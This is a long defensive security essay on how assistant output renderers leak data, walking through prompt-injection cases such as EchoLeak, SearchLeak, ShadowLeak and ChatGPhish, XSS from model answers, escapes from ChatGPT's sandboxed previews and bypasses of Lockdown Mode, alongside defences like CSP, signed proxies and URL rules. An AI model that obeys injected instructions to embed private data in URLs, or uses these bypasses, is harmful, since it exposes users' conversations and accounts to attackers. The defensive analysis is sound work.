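Even a model that could picture layouts perfectly from text would need the font and the width of the window, which the text doesn't contain. An operator could supply both for a known surface, but the model would then be doing the renderer's job more slowly and with more chance of error. Chong's software turned each text drawing into an image in negligible time, whereas models took between less than a second and more than 84 seconds to read one as text. So a model could in principle work out the layout from text for a surface the operator knows, but that gives little reason to avoid rendering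 the text.

A text filter can still help here. It can detect several lines of similar length filled with block characters, without identifying what they depict, and send that answer for a closer check. Anthropic's probe similarly passes 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute.

### Content that is somewhere else

A filter can assess a remote image only by its address, because the text doesn't contain the image itself. Knowing the exact font and window doesn't change this. The filter can check whether the server is on an approved list, or whether the address carries a suspiciously long string of data.

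If an injected instruction has put private data into an image's address, a filter that fetches the image to inspect it delivers that data to the attacker, as Slack's link previews did. The server can also send the filter a harmless picture and the reader a different one a moment later. The same applies to the page behind a link and to a script that downloads more code when it runs. Unless the operator trusts the server, the safe choice is to block the address, even if the text around it is harmless.

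### What theory says about perfect filters

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain kinds of output filtering must fail however good the filter is. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can tell for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable, but they concede that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack. Their other result covers answers of limited length. If a user can have the model disguise its answer in any reversible way, and can undo the disguise in private, then any harmless-looking answer might be a forbidden one, so a filter that doesn't know the disguise must permit everything or nothing. This assumes that the model applies the disguise correctly, and that the rule forbids any text from which the recipient can recover forbidden content. In *On the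 Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to show that for any model, one can build another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's outputs, even if the filter does more computing than the model. Their main proof requires a specially built model, which they call contrived, a measure of harm that the filter can't consult, and time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. They accept that filtering is easy wherever harm is easy to recognise.

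These results still allow a filter to enforce some simple rules exactly. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce any string, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. An algorithm can decide this for "no image addresses outside these three sites" but not for "no program that would ever delete a file." The theorem doesn't apply to models with a length limit, and it sets no minimum on a filter's average error, so an imperfect filter may still be accurate in everyday use.

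Amer and colleagues also show how a monitor can exactly enforce some rules that no filter can enforce from the text. If the monitor sees everything a program does while it runs and can halt it before any step, it can block all the harmful actions on a list without predicting from the text what the program will do. For example, a browser that refuses to contact unapproved servers can stop a request for a remote image without judging the answer that caused it.

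## Links and images that load without a click

Blocking image requests in the browser is more dependable than filtering the answers that contain the images. Someone still has to decide which requests to block, and many of the published failures come from that decision.

### What a request for an image gives away

Suppose the library's assistant shows book covers from an outside service, and one cover has this address:

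```
https://covers.example.org/emma.jpg?width=300
```

The browser uses the site's name, covers.example.org, to find the server, then sends it everything after the name. The part after the question mark is the query, which here specifies a picture 300 pixels wide. Websites use queries for many ordinary purposes, and a query containing a member's email address is just as valid as one containing a width. OpenAI notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request, so an attacker needs only a normal web server to collect the data.

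Suppose a library member signs in and asks the assistant, which can see her loans, to summarise a review of a novel. Someone has hidden an instruction in the review page. The model follows it and adds image markup to the summary, with an address that points to a stranger's server and includes her loan history in the query string. When the chat window displays the summary, her browser requests the image, and her loan history is recorded in the stranger's server log. The image can be a single pixel, so she may notice nothing.

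Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the server receiving the request belongs to the attacker. Encryption hides the path and query only from those between the browser and the server, including the library's own network monitoring, unless the library decrypts its staff's and visitors' traffic. Even if the address contains no private data, the request reveals the reader's network address, the type of browser and the moment the answer appeared.

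Links can carry data in the same way, but the data isn't sent until someone clicks. The reader has a chance to notice first, though only a small one if the link's label hides the address.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides such attacks into a source (a way to influence the model) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Here, the review page is the source and the image is the sink. OpenAI says most attacks of this kind fail because the model refuses, but one email that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of their tests. The email read like a routine message about staff paperwork. OpenAI says programs that screen incoming text usually miss attacks this well developed, which is a good reason to put a firm limit on the sink.

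### The first repairs, in 2023

Roman Samoilenko made the first public report about ChatGPT in April 2023. In his attack, a website added instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, and the visitor then pasted both into ChatGPT. Willison (2023) called the method ingenious in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI by email the same year and recalls that the company showed little interest in fixing it.

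He had more success with Microsoft. Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, so a comment or an advertisement on that page could take over the conversation and leak other text from the page. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* records that he reported this on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it; his later retrospective dates the fix to May. Microsoft had added a content security policy (CSP) that let the browser load images from only four Bing addresses. Bing Chat needed these to display pictures it had generated, for example.

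OpenAI first tried to fix the leak in December 2023, when it made ChatGPT's web version check with an OpenAI server before loading each image. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this half-baked because OpenAI could have blocked all outside images instead, and predicted that a creative attacker would get past the check. Rehberger reported several ways to do so in October 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. The leak became more serious once ChatGPT gained access to the user's chat history, because it could then expose old conversations as well as new ones.

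Ways for attackers to bypass Microsoft's lists also came to light in 2025 and 2026, although its fix had initially looked better than OpenAI's. The browser compared a site's name with a short list that anyone could read, while nobody outside OpenAI knew how its check worked.

### Loading no remote images

An operator can avoid the decision by loading no remote images. The chat program then shows the image's description instead, or a link that the reader may choose to open. The program can still load images stored on the operator's own server and images the model generates, provided that it doesn't fetch anything from an address the model wrote.

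How much people lose when outside images are blocked depends on what they use the assistant for. A library's assistant could no longer show book covers from outside services. A shopping assistant would be close to useless without product photos, and someone who asks what a lapwing looks like wants a picture.

OpenAI offers this restriction as part of an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT may then show no images in regular answers and can't retrieve any from the web, although users can still upload pictures and generate new ones. The setting also limits other features that could send data out. Browsing uses only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date. Deep Research, which compiles long reports from many web pages, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself, don't work. Code that ChatGPT writes in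 its Canvas editor can't use the network. In workplaces, however, connected apps stay on unless an administrator turns them off.

OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. Check Point, a security company, found a leak through web page previews, which OpenAI fixed on 18 September 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction*. An injected instruction can also still distort the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the setting as unnecessary for most users, which is reasonable given what they would lose, mostly through its restrictions on browsing and agents. An operator whose assistant mainly answers in words can turn off remote images alone and lose very little.

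### Lists of approved sites

The next option is to load images only from sites on a list. The operator can enforce the list in a text filter, which removes other addresses from the answer, or in the reader's browser by means of a CSP. For the library, the policy might be one line that its server sends along with the chat page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self' https://covers.example.org
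```

The browser will then load images only from the library's own site and the cover service. It applies the rule at the time of the request, after parsing, so it blocks images from other sites however the model wrote them, even if a filter missed them. The browser can also report each blocked request to the library. A report may mean that someone tried an attack, or only that the list lacks a site the assistant needs.

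A CSP covers one web page. It doesn't protect someone reading the same answer in Slack, an email or a phone app, and it doesn't stop a reader from clicking a link to another site. It also doesn't apply to requests that start on the AI company's servers, which an attack called ShadowLeak used in 2025. A crafted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research to look for private data in a user's Gmail account and visit a web address containing it. The attack worked every time in researchers' repeated tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request might never appear in the records of the user's browser or employer, because neither made it.

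Users see a blank space wherever a harmless image comes from an unapproved site. OpenAI argues that rigid lists suit a general assistant badly because people visit far more than a handful of well-known sites. It also warns about redirects, in which one site forwards the visitor to another. A program that checks only the first address can end up on a site it would have refused. Browsers avoid this problem for images because they also check a redirect's destination against the CSP.

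A list of approved sites has another, less obvious weakness, because approving a site means approving everything on it, including any service there that fetches other addresses on request.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had such a service on its list. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question about her work and Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal files it needed for the answer. She didn't have to open the email or click anything.

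Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public reports. Microsoft had three defences in place, and all of them failed:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming material. The email was worded as an ordinary request to a human colleague, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Markdown has more than one notation for links and images, and the filter recognised the usual one. The renderer recognised another as well, so an address that the filter had passed over became a working image.
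- A CSP stopped the browser from loading images from unknown sites. It did allow a Microsoft Teams service that creates previews, and this service would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams contacted the attacker.

The filter failed because the renderer recognized a link notation that the filter didn't. Adding that notation to the filter fixes this case, but the two programs may still interpret other text differently. It is safer to filter after parsing, when the renderer has a list of the links and images it is about to display, each with its address. The chat program can then drop every unapproved address, regardless of the notation used.

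Microsoft fixed the flaw in Copilot on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral expect that lists of approved addresses, a strict CSP, a proxy that accepts only signed addresses, and human confirmation would have stopped the leak. They expect that labelling outside text in the prompt, restricting the format of the answer, and scanning outgoing traffic for private data would fail if used alone. These conclusions rest on reasoning, since they state that they ran no experiments, although one passage mentions "our tests". The CSP would need to be strict because Copilot already had one, and a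 single unsuitable entry made it useless.

### SearchLeak

A year later, Microsoft fixed a similar flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, which Varonis named SearchLeak. The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own site, so tools that warn about suspicious links were unlikely to flag it. The link contained a search query, which Copilot followed as an instruction as soon as the victim clicked.

Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put the subject line of an email, where some services place login codes, in an image address. Copilot disabled markup only after it had finished writing, so the browser had already requested the image. The only remaining defence, the CSP, would have blocked the attacker's site, but it allowed every address on Bing. When a user gives Bing's image search the address of a picture, Bing's servers fetch the picture to analyse it. According to Varonis, they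 would also fetch an address containing stolen data.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak therefore got past the CSP in the same way, through two unrelated Microsoft services that were working as intended. The technique, called server-side request forgery, is more than a decade old. Varonis advises defenders to treat any approved site that fetches addresses for its users as a possible leak, and to clean answers as they are displayed.

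Checking a list for such services is feasible if the entries are narrow. Nobody can say with confidence what every server under a large search engine's domain will do with an address, but a host that only returns stored image files is much easier to vouch for. The library could copy the covers it needs to a host like that and remove everything else from its policy, though it would have to store the copies and keep them up to date.

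Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists SearchLeak as critical, fully fixed and not exploited, with a score of 6.5. The score is lower than EchoLeak's partly because the victim had to click. Without the click, the same formula would give 7.5, the score NVD gave EchoLeak.

An operator would learn little from either advisory about how to avoid the same mistake. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish record of EchoLeak, repeats Microsoft's one-sentence description of "AI command injection" that discloses information over a network. The SearchLeak advisory uses nearly the same words. Neither mentions images, filters or a CSP, and both list the flaw under command injection, so anyone who searches a vulnerability database for display problems will probably miss them.

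### Fetching images through a proxy

The Teams service was acting as a proxy, a server that makes requests on someone else's behalf. A chat operator can deliberately use one so that the reader's browser requests every image from the operator's server, which fetches it from its source. This hides the reader's network address and browser details from the outside site. It also lets the operator limit file sizes, block requests to addresses inside its own network and scan what comes back.

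However, a plain proxy doesn't stop the leak this section began with. The stranger's server still receives the full address, including the reading list, but from the library instead of the member. An operator who installs a proxy for privacy and then loosens the CSP because "everything goes through us" has made things worse.

The proxy has to refuse addresses that the model made up, and signing lets it do so. When a trusted part of the system, such as the catalogue search, finds a cover, it signs the cover's address by attaching a code that only it can compute, often with an expiry time. The proxy ignores any address without a valid code. This protection fails if the chat program signs every address in an answer, because it will then sign the attacker's too.

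Readers barely notice a proxy when it works. The operator has to carry its traffic and maintain it, and images from sources outside the signing system don't appear.

### Asking the reader first

A chat program can also ask the user before it loads anything. Continue's developers chose this after VerSprite's report, and OpenAI uses a version called Safe Url. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the model to try another way. OpenAI applies this to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

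Showing only the URL in the prompt isn't enough, because most people can't tell from a long string of letters and digits whether it contains their data. The prompt needs to show the information itself so that people can see, for example, that a site they have never heard of is about to receive their home address.

Confirmation also becomes less effective the more often it is requested. OpenAI acknowledges that frequent warnings teach people to click through without thinking. If the library's assistant asked before loading every book cover, members would soon approve everything, including the one harmful image. Confirmation is therefore best kept for the rare cases that other rules don't handle.

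### OpenAI's rule for public addresses

OpenAI published such a rule in January 2026, in a blog post and in a paper called *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The rule depends on whether the exact address existed on the public web before the conversation and independently of it, rather than on whether the site is trustworthy. If it did, the address is much less likely to contain anything from the conversation.

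ChatGPT checks whether a crawler has already recorded the link's exact address. The crawler records public pages much as a search engine does, and has no access to conversations or accounts. If it hasn't recorded the address, ChatGPT either has the model try a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

The cover address above would pass if the crawler had recorded it. Adding a member's name to the query creates a different address, which fails because the crawler has never recorded it. Nobody has to recognise the name as private or decode a disguised version of it. Redirects and obscure sites also matter less, because the result no longer depends on a site's reputation.

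Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that, as far as Rehberger knows, ChatGPT also accepts any address the user typed into the chat. This exception is mostly harmless, because an address the user typed in full can't contain what she says afterwards.

The rule leaves a small leak, which OpenAI's paper acknowledges. The model can no longer write data into an address, but it can still choose between existing addresses, and the choice conveys something. If an attacker has *N* public pages that the crawler has recorded, one request can reveal at most

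log₂ *N* bits.

With two pages to choose from, a request can reveal only a yes or no. With a thousand, it can reveal about ten bits, or roughly two letters of the alphabet, whereas an unrestricted address could carry whole paragraphs. Repeated requests add up, so the rule slows theft but doesn't prevent it. Even a single yes or no can be serious, for example if it reveals whether someone has a particular illness. To restrict the leak further, Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes after the first visit, or refusing to load the same address twice in a session. He calls the rule a significant improvement and thinks the main practical risk is that OpenAI's own developers will forget to use it in new products. That concern is reasonable, because they often forgot to use the 2023 check.

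Users may see a warning for addresses that are new, personal or private, such as a page published this morning or a document that only their colleagues can open. The burden is greater for other operators, because they would need a crawler and an index of the web.

A rule can also check where an address came from. Anthropic allowed a Claude tool for fetching web pages to visit only addresses that the user had supplied or that a search had returned. This blocks the simplest leak, in which the model builds an address out of private data. But Willison (2026) explains that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher built a site whose pages kept offering Claude new links to choose from, and Claude's choices spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. According to Willison, Anthropic had already found the gap, and closed it by no longer letting the tool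 follow links inside fetched pages. As a result, the tool can't browse the way people normally do, by following links from page to page.

The attack on Claude used the same kind of leak that OpenAI's rule still allows, but the attacker's site could generate as many new links as it needed. Under OpenAI's rule, an attacker can use only pages the crawler has already recorded.

### ChatGPhish and the stranger's links

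These rules all aim to stop private data from leaking. An image or link can also do harm through what it brings to the reader, as the security company Permiso showed in May 2026.

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes how a hidden instruction in a web page made ChatGPT add a false security notice to its summary of the page. When a user opened the page in Firefox and asked for a summary, ChatGPT wrote a proper one, then added a notice that a new device had been connected to the user's account, with a link to the researchers' site. Nothing in the answer showed that the notice came from the page and not from OpenAI. The result was the same on the code-sharing site GitHub and on a page the researchers hosted themselves. Permiso stresses that the fault isn't in Firefox, which only passed on the page's text.

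In another version, the notice contained an image of a QR code. A reader who scanned it would open the attacker's site on a phone, without the protections on her computer and without having seen the address written out. A text filter can't catch this, because the code is in a picture on someone else's server.

Permiso also correctly counts the image request itself as a leak, since it reveals the reader's network address, browser and time of reading to the attacker. This leak is less serious than EchoLeak because the published demonstrations don't extract any of the conversation. The phishing is the more serious finding.

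OpenAI's public-address rule had been in place for months by then. Permiso's report doesn't discuss the rule, so we can't tell from it whether ChatGPT failed to apply the rule to these images or applied it and let them through. The second is quite possible, because the fixed address of an image on a public page contains nobody's secrets, and the rule is designed to allow such images. OpenAI states that the rule doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of attempts to deceive the reader.

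Permiso first reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI's bug-reporting programme marked the report "not reproducible". Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which the programme first marked "not applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published on 29 May. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures*, written after the disclosure, OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem. The Hacker News account includes no comment from OpenAI. A report is marked as a duplicate when someone has already reported the issue, whether or not it has been fixed. Without a public statement that OpenAI has fixed it, anyone responsible for ChatGPT users should assume that a summary can still contain a stranger's links.

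eWeek advises people to avoid asking ChatGPT to summarise web pages unless they trust the site. That gives up one of the most useful things an assistant does. A chat program could instead mark which links came from the summarised page, print the name of the destination site beside each label, and load no images from that page. Readers would still get their summary, and a supposed security notice from OpenAI would carry the name of an unfamiliar website. Some people would click anyway.

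### When a vendor calls it intended behaviour

OpenAI's "not applicable" resembles Google's first answer about its Antigravity editor, in which Google classed image leaks as intended behaviour. This position is defensible, because browsers and mail programs have displayed strangers' links and images for decades, and people don't consider a browser defective for opening the page it was told to open. Readers also use links to check whether an assistant's answer is true, so an assistant that shows none is less safe in another respect. Every attack in this section also needs a successful injection first, so a vendor may reasonably prefer to work on preventing injections, particularly when Microsoft knows of no real victims of EchoLeak or SearchLeak.

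The comparison with a browser holds for links that the reader chooses to click, but it is much weaker for images that load by themselves. A web page's author chooses its images but normally can't see the visitor's email. A chat assistant may have access to both the email and a stranger's instructions, and can write an image address that combines them. The lack of known victims is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the theft of a subject line leaves only one image request as a trace, possibly in server logs that the victim's employer can't see.

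Links are useful enough to justify showing them with their destinations visible, but their usefulness doesn't justify automatically loading any image address a model writes. Operators don't have to wait for vendors to agree on this. The library can add the policy line above to a page it controls in minutes, and if the policy is too strict, the worst result is that a book cover doesn't load.

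## Web pages that run inside the chat

An answer may also contain scripts, which a policy that limits images doesn't restrict. Scripts are small programs in an HTML page that the browser runs while it displays the page. An image address makes the browser send one request, and a link does the same when clicked, but a script can read the page it is on, send any number of requests and act on the replies.

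Suppose a member asks the library's assistant when a book borrowed today is due back. The assistant could write a small page that works it out:

```
<p>Due back: <span id="due"></span></p>
<script>
  const d = new Date();
  d.setDate(d.getDate() + 21);
  document.getElementById("due").textContent = d.toDateString();
</script>
```

The script adds 21 days to today's date and writes the result after "Due back". If the chat program treats this answer as part of its own page, the browser runs the script as the library's own code.

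Browsers decide what a script can access by the origin of the page it runs in (its protocol, site name and port), regardless of who wrote the script. A script running in the library's page can read everything else there, including a signed-in member's loans. It can also send requests to the library's server, and the browser normally attaches the member's login to them, so the server can't easily distinguish them from requests made by her own clicks. The due-date script has all of this access, although it doesn't use it.

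### Cross-site scripting from a model's answer

An attacker can gain those powers through cross-site scripting (XSS) if a site displays untrusted text without checking or encoding it. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, an August 2026 study of web applications built on language models, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually doesn't create this flaw, since the website still has to display untrusted markup as live HTML. But the attacker can get the model to write or reconstruct the script instead of submitting it to the site, so a check on incoming text may find no markup.

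In 2024, Rehberger showed that a prompt could make the model in the chat program of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, return a script, which the chat page ran immediately. The script could read the token that kept the user signed in, which was enough to take over the account. DeepSeek has since fixed the flaw.

Security specialists call this reflected XSS, because the script comes straight back in the reply. In stored XSS, the application saves the answer, perhaps in a support ticket or chat history, and shows it to someone else later. Stored XSS is usually worse. For example, if a librarian opens a member's saved conversation, the script runs with the librarian's permissions, which may include access to every member's record.

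Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian didn't measure how often models produce such scripts, leaving that to future work. Their experiment tested server-side request forgery, the technique behind SearchLeak's final step. They built a concert-ticket site whose assistant could fetch any web address, and tried to make it fetch internal pages that outsiders can't reach. In April 2026 they ran each of four direct attacks ten times on each of seven models. Five of the models were vulnerable to at least one attack. Llama 3.3 70B complied all 40 times, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

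A stricter system prompt, with a list of permitted addresses, stopped every direct attack. It was less reliable when the researchers hid the instruction in a customer's review of a concert. GPT-oss 120B went from following the hidden instruction five times in ten to never following it, but Llama went from six times in ten to all ten. The researchers had also strengthened the review with a false notice that the list had grown, so Llama's rise doesn't show that the stricter prompt made it worse. All ten attempts also took place in one conversation, so an early success or refusal could influence the later ones.

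The experiment therefore gives no rate for XSS, but it is relevant to one possible defence, telling the model never to write HTML. This works only while the model follows the rule. Llama followed a similar rule under direct attack but broke it all ten times when the attack was hidden in a review. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend prompt rules as an extra safeguard, with the main protection in the application, which should encode or sanitise the answer before displaying it.

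### Displaying markup as plain text

Encoding is the simplest defence. If the chat program encodes the angle brackets, the member sees the due-date page's code and none of it runs.

Encoding the whole answer also removes its formatting, so a table of opening hours written in HTML would appear as text full of tags. Most chat programs can avoid this by converting Markdown themselves and encoding only the raw HTML within it. This keeps headings, lists, tables and links, but not custom layouts or anything interactive. The converter also has to restrict links to ordinary web and mail addresses, because browsers can treat some other kinds of address as code.

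For many assistants this is enough. A programmer who asks for HTML usually wants to read and copy it anyway.

### Removing the dangerous parts

Some applications, such as a mail assistant that has to preserve a newsletter's layout, need more formatting than Markdown offers. They can use a sanitiser, which parses the HTML and deletes every element and attribute that isn't on a list of permitted ones. A sanitiser would keep the first line of the due-date page and delete the script, leaving "Due back:" with nothing after it.

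Sanitised HTML can keep its tables, colours and columns, but it loses anything that needs a program, such as calculators, quizzes and charts that respond to the mouse. A strict list of allowed elements also excludes forms and some styling, because forms can collect passwords and styling can cover the real page with a fake message.

Sanitising is harder to get right than encoding because it depends on predicting how the browser will read the markup. Browsers repair malformed HTML instead of rejecting it. If a sanitiser repairs it differently, markup it let through as harmless can become a script in the browser. An operator should use a well-maintained sanitiser and keep it up to date, rather than write one from scratch with search patterns.

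Cleaning should be the last step before display, because a later step that edits the HTML can undo it. If a chat window shows unfinished answers, each new piece needs cleaning before it appears. Copilot failed to do this in SearchLeak.

### Running the page in a sandboxed frame

People increasingly ask assistants for working programs, such as a budget calculator or a small game, and neither encoding nor sanitising can provide one. The chat program then has to run code that it can't trust. The usual way is to put the code in a frame, a web page displayed inside another, and have the browser restrict it:

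```
<iframe sandbox="allow-scripts"
        src="https://previews.example.net/due-date"></iframe>
```

The word "sandbox" blocks most of what a page can normally do, and each permission listed after it restores one ability. Here the page may run scripts, but it can't open new windows, submit forms, start downloads or replace the page around it.

The frame loads from a different domain than the library's site. The sandbox above stops the program from acting as part of any site, but someone may later mistakenly add a permission that lets it act as part of the site it loads from. With a separate domain, that would be the preview site, which holds no accounts. If the frame loaded from the library's own domain, the program could reach the main page and even remove its own sandbox.

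The sandbox doesn't stop the program from contacting other servers, so the preview page also needs a CSP that blocks outside connections. The main page needs a CSP too, to limit which addresses the frame may load. Otherwise the program could send data out by loading an outside address in its own frame with the data included in the address.

The network block is needed even though the program can't read the chat. The model that wrote the program has read the chat, and an injected instruction can make it copy private details into the code. The separate domain protects the member's account, but the network block is what keeps the page from sending those details out.

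A page isolated this thoroughly can still calculate, draw and respond to clicks. It can't show live weather or a map from an outside service, and it can use only the fonts and code libraries that the operator supplies. It also can't save anything between visits or identify the user. These limits hardly matter for a calculator, but they rule out many applications people want to build. Some products therefore ask the user to approve individual connections. This restores some of those features, but it also brings back the problem of users who approve everything.

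### A maths component that trusted any sender

ChatGPT displays HTML from a conversation in a frame of this kind, called a preview. In October 2026 the security firm Parameter Labs found a way around the frame. The researchers could share a ChatGPT conversation through an ordinary public link and run their own code in the account of any signed-in user who opened the link. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes the method in detail.

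ChatGPT ran the preview in a frame on a separate web address, and code inside the frame couldn't read the main page. But the same conversation contained an interactive graph, and ChatGPT loaded a maths library called MathLive into the main page to draw it. MathLive has an on-screen keyboard that other frames can adjust by sending it messages. Browsers allow such messages between different sites, which is safe only if the receiving page checks who sent them.

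MathLive didn't check who sent a message that changed the keyboard's layout. The layout could contain HTML, which MathLive inserted into the main page without cleaning it. That HTML could open a second frame, this one without a sandbox and with chatgpt.com's identity. ChatGPT's CSP still blocked scripts written directly into the page, but it allowed scripts from YouTube, and the researchers found a way to use that exception. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) rightly treats the YouTube exception as secondary. Even without it, an untrusted preview could have put HTML into the main site.

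In a test between separate accounts, the code listed the recipient's recent conversations, opened a private one and sent a small part of it to the researchers' server. According to Goyal, the code could have done anything on the site that the account's owner could do. The most reliable version needed one click on the Preview button, but a later version opened the preview automatically.

Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced the attack and raised the flaw's rating to P1, the most serious category. It had fixed the flaw by 26 October, when ChatGPT's web versions rejected the messages. Parameter reports no use of the flaw against real users. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought the $5,000 reward was a bit low for such a serious flaw.

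A security test of the graph or the preview by itself would have passed, because each was harmless alone. Parameter learned this from a failed attempt, in which the public link kept a file containing the HTML but dropped the graph. The file could still send its messages, but nothing on the main page could receive them.

An operator who offers previews should list every component on the main page that accepts messages, including those in third-party libraries. Each component should check the sender's address and accept only plain data, never HTML. Showing shared conversations on a domain where nobody is signed in would also help, because a script that escaped the preview would have no account to exploit. The only drawback is that readers couldn't continue the conversation on the same page.

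### What Lockdown Mode turns off

A month earlier, OpenAI had fixed another flaw in the same preview. The security company Check Point had used the flaw to bypass Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data.

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting is designed to block the outgoing request that would carry data to an attacker, even if an injected instruction reaches the model. It limits images, browsing, agents and Canvas code, and it stops ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse, though files that the user uploads still work.

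How Lockdown Mode treats connected apps depends on the account. On personal and self-serve business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's finance feature and shopping agents don't work at all. In workplaces with managed accounts, administrators choose the apps. OpenAI advises them to enable only apps they trust and, even in those, to avoid actions that write or change something unless they know an attacker couldn't see the result. For example, an agent that can add an event to a shared calendar is a greater risk than one that can only read the calendar, because an outsider might be able to read the event.

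Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or the user's ability to share conversations, and it doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI warns that data could still leak through enabled apps, newly discovered techniques or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". The last phrase would also fit Parameter's graph and preview, although that attack wasn't aimed at Lockdown Mode.

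### Pop-ups that escaped the preview

ChatGPT gained its HTML preview in February 2026, the same month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) reports that the preview used two nested sandboxed frames and asked the user before contacting an outside site. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* adds that the sandbox kept the page from accessing ChatGPT's cookies and stored data.

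In The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), Check Point explains that the sandbox's permissions allowed pop-up windows and exempted them from the sandbox's limits. OpenAI had tried to control pop-ups with JavaScript that intercepted each attempt to open a window, but Check Point found that another frame inside the preview still had the browser's original function for opening windows. A window opened from that frame could contact any server, even in Lockdown Mode.

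The consequences were worst in ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app, where such a window could open without a click. A malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured, could send the whole conversation to an attacker while the user chatted, presumably by having the model copy the conversation into the pages it wrote. Check Point also demonstrated a fake update pop-up with ChatGPT's icon, and a fake login page that appeared after the app had signed the user out.

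OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed both pop-up permissions from the outer frame. Check Point retested and found that the method no longer worked. OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Check Point published the flaw on 5 November and described no real attacks. Duggan found no CVE number for the flaw and no formal guidance from OpenAI to customers beyond the fix, so an administrator who follows only vulnerability databases may never hear of it.

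The repair is better than the original control because the browser enforces the sandbox's permissions from outside the frame, and a program inside can't change them. OpenAI's JavaScript ran within reach of the untrusted program, which could look for a copy of the function that OpenAI hadn't replaced. Lockdown Mode needs the same kind of limit for previews because they run on the user's own computer, and restricting ChatGPT's browsing to stored pages only controls requests from OpenAI's servers.

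### Why reading the HTML cannot replace isolation

A monitor that read the HTML could have flagged either attack if it had been told what to look for. Parameter's page sent messages to the page around it, and Check Point's page opened a window from a nested frame. Ordinary pages do these things too. A quiz may send its height to the surrounding page so that the frame can fit it, and a travel planner may open a timetable in a new window. A monitor that blocked all of this would reject many useful previews. One that allowed it would have needed information that wasn't in the HTML to catch the attacks, such as MathLive's missing check or the sandbox's permissions.

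Parameter's page could take over an account in mid-October, but repairs had stopped it from doing so by the end of the month. The page itself had not changed, so a filter that checks only the text has to give the same result on both dates.

Running the page in a test browser would help only if the test reproduced the surrounding application. Without the graph, Parameter's page would have sent its messages with no effect. A script can also delay its actions or behave differently when it detects a test.

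Isolation deserves more trust than checking pages by reading them, even though it failed seriously in both cases. Parameter found its flaw in a component that OpenAI had repaired only a month before. But both times the browser enforced the limits that OpenAI had set, and the mistake was in a permission or in a component outside the frame. People can review a list of permissions, and removing one closes that route for every page, however it is written, while a new filter rule covers only the pages that match it.

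Monitors are still useful alongside the frame. They can send answers without scripts to the ordinary Markdown display, which leaves fewer programs to isolate. They can also record which previews send messages or open windows, so that an operator can investigate a sudden increase. If a monitor misses something, the program should still be in a frame without access to any account or the network.

The library can avoid the problem by having its assistant work out the due date and reply with one sentence, which needs no script.

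## Pictures and QR codes made of characters

An answer that contains no script, link or image address can still send a reader to a dangerous site, because its characters can form a picture. This small one uses a block character and spaces:

```
█ █
█ █
███
█ █
█ █
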